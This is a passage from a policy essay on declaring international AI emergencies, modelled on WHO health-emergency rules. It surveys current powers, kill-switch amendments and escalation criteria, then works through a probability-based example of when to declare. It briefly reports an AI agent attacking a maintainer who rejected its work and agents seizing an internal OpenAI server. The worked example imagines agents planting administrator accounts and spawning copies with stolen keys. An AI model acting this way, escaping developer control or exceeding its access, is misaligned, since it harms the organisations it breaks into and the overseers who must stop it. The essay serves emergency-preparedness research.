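The forecasting methods are harder to apply to an AI emergency. An estimate like Imperial College's for Wuhan depends on how likely each case is to appear somewhere else, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents. It would be more useful to ask early on whether anyone can identify the model, how many copies are running, and whether their operator can stop them. A developer with good records might answer all three questions within hours, while no health ministry could answer the equivalent questions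 about a virus that quickly.

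## How could an AI emergency be declared while its scale is unclear?

Nobody today has a general power to declare an international AI emergency. WHO and the UN Security Council could act on some AI harms, and several governments have emergency powers that might cover others. Researchers and legislators have recently proposed triggers and new powers, but many of these proposals leave out who would decide or include no measure milder than a shutdown. WHO's record helps to answer who should decide and what milder measures are possible.

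### Who could declare one today?

WHO's Director-General could declare a PHEIC over an AI harm that spreads disease, such as the release of a virus designed with an AI model's help. According to the University of Ottawa, some researchers argued that the US retreat from its global health commitments met the definition of a PHEIC because it made the international spread of disease more likely. Even this very broad reading would not cover AI agents that break into computers without making anyone ill.

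The UN Security Council can find that a situation threatens international peace, and can then order binding measures. In September 2014, six weeks after Chan's declaration, it found that Ebola was such a threat. But the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, can each veto its decisions.

The UN has also created a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss AI governance, but neither can declare an emergency. A paper for the think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), judged that no international institution yet looked well suited to handling a global AI crisis. Chatham House suggested that the UN's technology office write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, a step that would not require a treaty.

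In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The next exchange in a wider dialogue was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In early November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

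Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement included that agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

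A working channel would let one government warn the other but would not alert anyone else. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if runaway agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking.

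The European Union has the procedure most like WHO's. Under the AI Act, if a panel of independent scientists suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can then evaluate the model, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer if it refuses. But these powers concern particular models on the EU market, and an alert does not warn the rest of the world.

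National powers are broader but mostly untested on AI. The US president can declare a national emergency under a 1976 law that does not define the term. But The Future Society, a think tank, notes that no federal plan covers an AI system crossing a dangerous capability threshold. China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, but no government has used this power since Parliament created it in 2004. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government still lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis (Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

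### What have people proposed?

Some proposals mainly call for better plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended emergency protocols for AI systems that escape human control. An article in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, argued that plans for cyberattacks are a poor substitute for AI emergency plans. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon has not breached any computer, so a cyberattack plan would call in the wrong people.

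The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted British officials to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models, according to TIME. Members of both houses of Parliament have since tried to add stronger powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting a minister switch off AI systems or data centres that posed a "catastrophic risk", and 11 MPs backed him (TechRound). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar "kill switch" in the House of Lords (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government resisted his amendment, saying "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

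*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed criteria. It proposes a series of eight tests, partly modelled on the IHR, that sorts incidents into those needing international coordination, those needing only an alert, and those needing neither. Three kinds of event go straight to the top level before anyone has confirmed harm.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Consequence |
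| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gomez and colleagues | AI help with a mass-casualty weapon, theft of a model, or loss of developer control; or severe harm that crosses borders | Not named | International coordination |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Conditions that governments define in advance | National governments, with AI safety institutes given a crisis role | Shutdown protocols, software fixes and ready-made international agreements |
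| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | An AI-enabled disaster, such as a terrorist attack | The British government | Compulsory disclosure and limits on public access to models |
| Sobel amendment | "Catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or life | A British minister | Shutdown of AI systems or data centres |
| Clement-Jones amendment | A threat to national security | The British government | Shutdown of AI systems or data centres |
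| US–China channel | A "serious" incident, not publicly defined | Either government | A warning to the other |

The two shutdown amendments tie the official finding of danger to a shutdown, the most disruptive response. A minister whose only option was to switch off systems that hospitals use would want to be nearly certain first, and would probably act late.

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten real incidents. Five reached the top level, two produced an alert and three required no international response. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events. They gave a less clear result for the Grok image generator, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. The paper rates the combined harm at severity 4 to 5 in one place and at 3 in another, which is below the severity test's minimum of 4.

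In another case, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The case met the criteria only for an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. Investigators may often lack that information during a fast-moving incident, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed the attack on its servers in July 2026.

By contrast, the criteria could have been met six days before the July attack. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents controlled an internal server, which plausibly counts as loss of developer control. But OpenAI would have had to classify and report its own discovery, and Gomez and colleagues note that developers have the least incentive to report.

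### What should trigger a declaration?

WHO has either used most of the rules below or suffered from not having them. Nobody has declared an AI emergency, so the case for applying these rules to AI rests on analogy, except where an AI or computer incident provides direct evidence.

The trigger for declaring an AI emergency should be risk, not proven scale. In January 2020, some members of the WHO's emergency committee wanted to see the coronavirus spreading within a second country first, and the declaration came a week late. Most current AI reporting rules have a similar weakness because they require harm to have already occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model is a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

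An AI version of the three PHEIC conditions might read as follows:

- AI systems are acting in a way that nobody authorised, and no known operator has shown that it can stop them
- they could reach other organisations or countries
- containing them may require joint action

None of these conditions requires counting victims. Numerical thresholds work better for harm that people can count at once. EU rules for banks, for example, include thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, and a bank usually knows quickly when its customers can't log in. But it may not know for weeks that an AI agent has a hidden account on its servers.

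Unknown scale should count as a reason to act when other evidence suggests the known cases are only part of the total. Tedros treated it as one for Ebola in May 2026, citing signs such as two infected travellers with no link to each other. For AI, comparable signs would be victims with no common supplier, or agents active when the developer's records show no activity. A rule requiring at least two such signs would have excluded the computer failures of November 2026, which had ordinary causes.

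The authority should be able to declare on the victims' evidence alone, since developers may withhold theirs, as China did in January 2020. Developers with reassuring records would then have a reason to produce them quickly. Governments may also gain powers to demand those records. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a new British government clause would allow ministers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

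### Who should decide, and for how long?

One named official should decide whether to declare an AI emergency, and outside experts should review the decision within days, as they did for Ebola in May 2026. In January 2020, by contrast, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited to declare an emergency over COVID-19 while his expert committee was split. The experts reviewing an AI declaration could publish their vote and the arguments on both sides without naming individual members, as WHO did for mpox in 2022.

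The hardest objection is that no neutral body exists that both Washington and Beijing would trust with this decision. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China would accept inspections of confidential models. They also found that when people dispute who is in charge during a crisis, the response fragments or stalls.

A group of willing governments could set up a first version without global agreement. Each could name an official who may declare an emergency when organisations in that country are victims, and the others could agree in advance how to respond. Africa CDC, a regional body, has already declared a health emergency of its own. The developer's government could not block a declaration by the victims' government. Countries outside the group could ignore the declaration, but they would still hear the warning.

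The group would also need to share information widely. Under its cyber bill, the British government wants to restrict some international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence allies, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If such a limit applied to warnings about AI agents, countries such as Japan and India might not receive them.

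A false alarm could badly damage a company, and a government might use one against a rival's industry. Mexico lost trade in 2009 to restrictions that WHO had advised against. An authority could reduce this danger by first describing the agents' behaviour without naming a developer, roughly as Hugging Face's first announcement did in July. It could name the developer once the developer's records matched the victim's. If the suspected developer was Chinese or American, it would be sensible to raise the matter through the US–China channel before announcing it.

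Automatic expiry would further limit the damage. A PHEIC declaration has no end date, and the swine flu emergency outlasted the uncertainty that justified it. An AI declaration could lapse after 14 days unless the official renewed it with new reasons. Two weeks is a guess, based on the nine days it took OpenAI to link its agents to the July attack.

The official should publish reasons for each condition on the day of the declaration. WHO's secrecy about its swine flu advisers made honest decisions look suspect. Details of any software flaw, however, would have to stay private until the owners of vulnerable systems had fixed it.

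### What should follow a declaration?

Declaring an AI emergency should not by itself trigger costly measures. In 2009, WHO's move to its top pandemic phase triggered vaccine contracts. An AI authority should be able to declare an emergency without switching anything off, then decide on each shutdown separately, with a higher threshold than for the declaration.

A declaration could instead trigger low-effort actions that companies had agreed to in advance. Developers would preserve their logs and search them for the same behaviour. Cloud providers would look for the agents on their own networks, and every participating organisation would have the name of someone to call. Experience with WHO declarations supports agreeing on such actions beforehand. Most governments did little after the COVID-19 declaration, but the 2026 Ebola declaration automatically started the 100-day research programme.

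Some harms will spread faster than officials can act. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. If it started from a single machine, the number of infected computers doubled about every 80 minutes on average. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, some British hospital trusts had shut down their systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough.

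WannaCry was not an AI system, but its speed suggests that containment in the first hours must not depend on a declaration. Network operators and developers need advance permission to suspend accounts and disconnect machines. The declaration would then help to warn organisations not yet reached by the AI agents, and to prevent improvised shutdowns like those British hospitals made.

### A worked example

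Suppose a Danish shipping company and a Canadian insurer each find an AI agent creating administrator accounts on their servers. The companies share no supplier or customer, but the agents use the same unusual sequence of commands. Both companies report it to an authority with the powers described above. The commands suggest that the agents run on a particular developer's model, but the developer has kept logs for only 60% of the activity in the relevant period.

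The authority wants to know whether the event is serious, meaning that the agents are still reaching new organisations and no known operator can stop them. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning. The authority treats missing a serious event as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so under the threshold rule it declares an emergency if the probability that the event is serious is above 10%. It can also send security teams a confidential notice, which delivers 30% of a declaration's benefit and, if mistaken, does a tenth of the damage of a mistaken declaration.

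With both options available, the notice is worth sending when the chance that the event is serious is above about 4%, and a full declaration is better above 12.5%. If a mistaken declaration does one unit of damage, mistakenly switching off the model for every customer would do 20 units, and switching it off in a serious event would avert 30. Switching it off is therefore worthwhile only above 40%.

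After six hours, the authority has the two reports and the matching commands. It assumes that 1 in 20 such pairs turns out to be serious. The others might come from a criminal using one tool on two targets, or from a security test that went to the wrong address. With a 5% chance that this pair is serious, the authority sends the notice but does not declare an emergency.

By hour 24, security teams that received the notice have found the same activity at three more unconnected organisations in two more countries. The developer has matched two of the five victims to accounts in its surviving logs, and it suspends those accounts.

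The three new victims are the important evidence. If such a finding is four times as likely in a serious event as otherwise, the probability that the event is serious rises from 5% to about 17%.

The three unmatched victims are only weak evidence that some of the activity bypassed the developer's ordinary service. Even if all of it went through that service, logs covering 60% of the service's activity would match two or fewer of the five victims about 32% of the time by chance. Exactly two matches would be about a third more likely if only half the activity went through the service, which raises the probability of that case to 22%.

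The authority therefore declares an emergency at hour 24 but does not order a shutdown. The decision to declare depends heavily on the new victims. If finding them were only twice as likely in a serious event as otherwise, the probability of a serious event would be just over 12%, slightly too low to declare an emergency.

The authority could wait until hour 72, when the developer expects to recover the missing logs. If the benefit of a declaration halves each time the number of victims doubles, waiting is better only if doubling takes longer than about two days. Known victims rose from two to five in 18 hours, equivalent to doubling every 14 hours. Actual growth may have been slower, because the notice had prompted people to look for cases and some of those they found may have been old, as in Wuhan when testing expanded. But without evidence that growth was slow enough to justify waiting,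 it is better to declare.

| Hour | New evidence | Probability that the event is serious | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Two unconnected reports with matching commands | 5% | Confidential notice |
| 24 | Three more unconnected victims; developer matches two of five | 22% | Declare, without a shutdown |
| 72, first outcome | Agents are starting new agents with stolen account keys | 85% | Renew, and shut down the model |
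| 72, second outcome | Recovered logs trace all the activity to one customer, and it stops when the developer closes that customer's accounts | Below 1% | End the emergency and publish the reasons |

The table assumes that the first finding at hour 72 is 20 times as likely in a serious event as in a harmless one, and that the second is 50 times as likely in a harmless event as in a serious one. In the first case, a shutdown makes sense only if the agents still depend on the developer's service. If they were running on stolen copies of the model, switching off the service would harm customers without stopping the agents.

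The declaration would be reversed if a single known operator turned out to have run all the agents, and they stopped when the developer cut that operator off. A statement from the developer that it had found nothing more in its incomplete logs should not be enough. A day without new reports should not be enough either, unless organisations were still searching.

The result also depends on how many organisations act on the declaration. If only one in ten did, the benefit would fall by nine-tenths and the basic threshold would rise from 10% to 53%, so a probability of 22% would no longer justify declaring an emergency.

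Companies may also do only what each country's law requires. When governments objected separately to Grok's sexualised images, its developer, xAI, blocked the images only where they were illegal, according to Just Security. Participating governments would therefore need to write the agreed duties, such as preserving and searching logs, into their own laws before an emergency. Few countries appear to have made equivalent legal changes for PHEICs.
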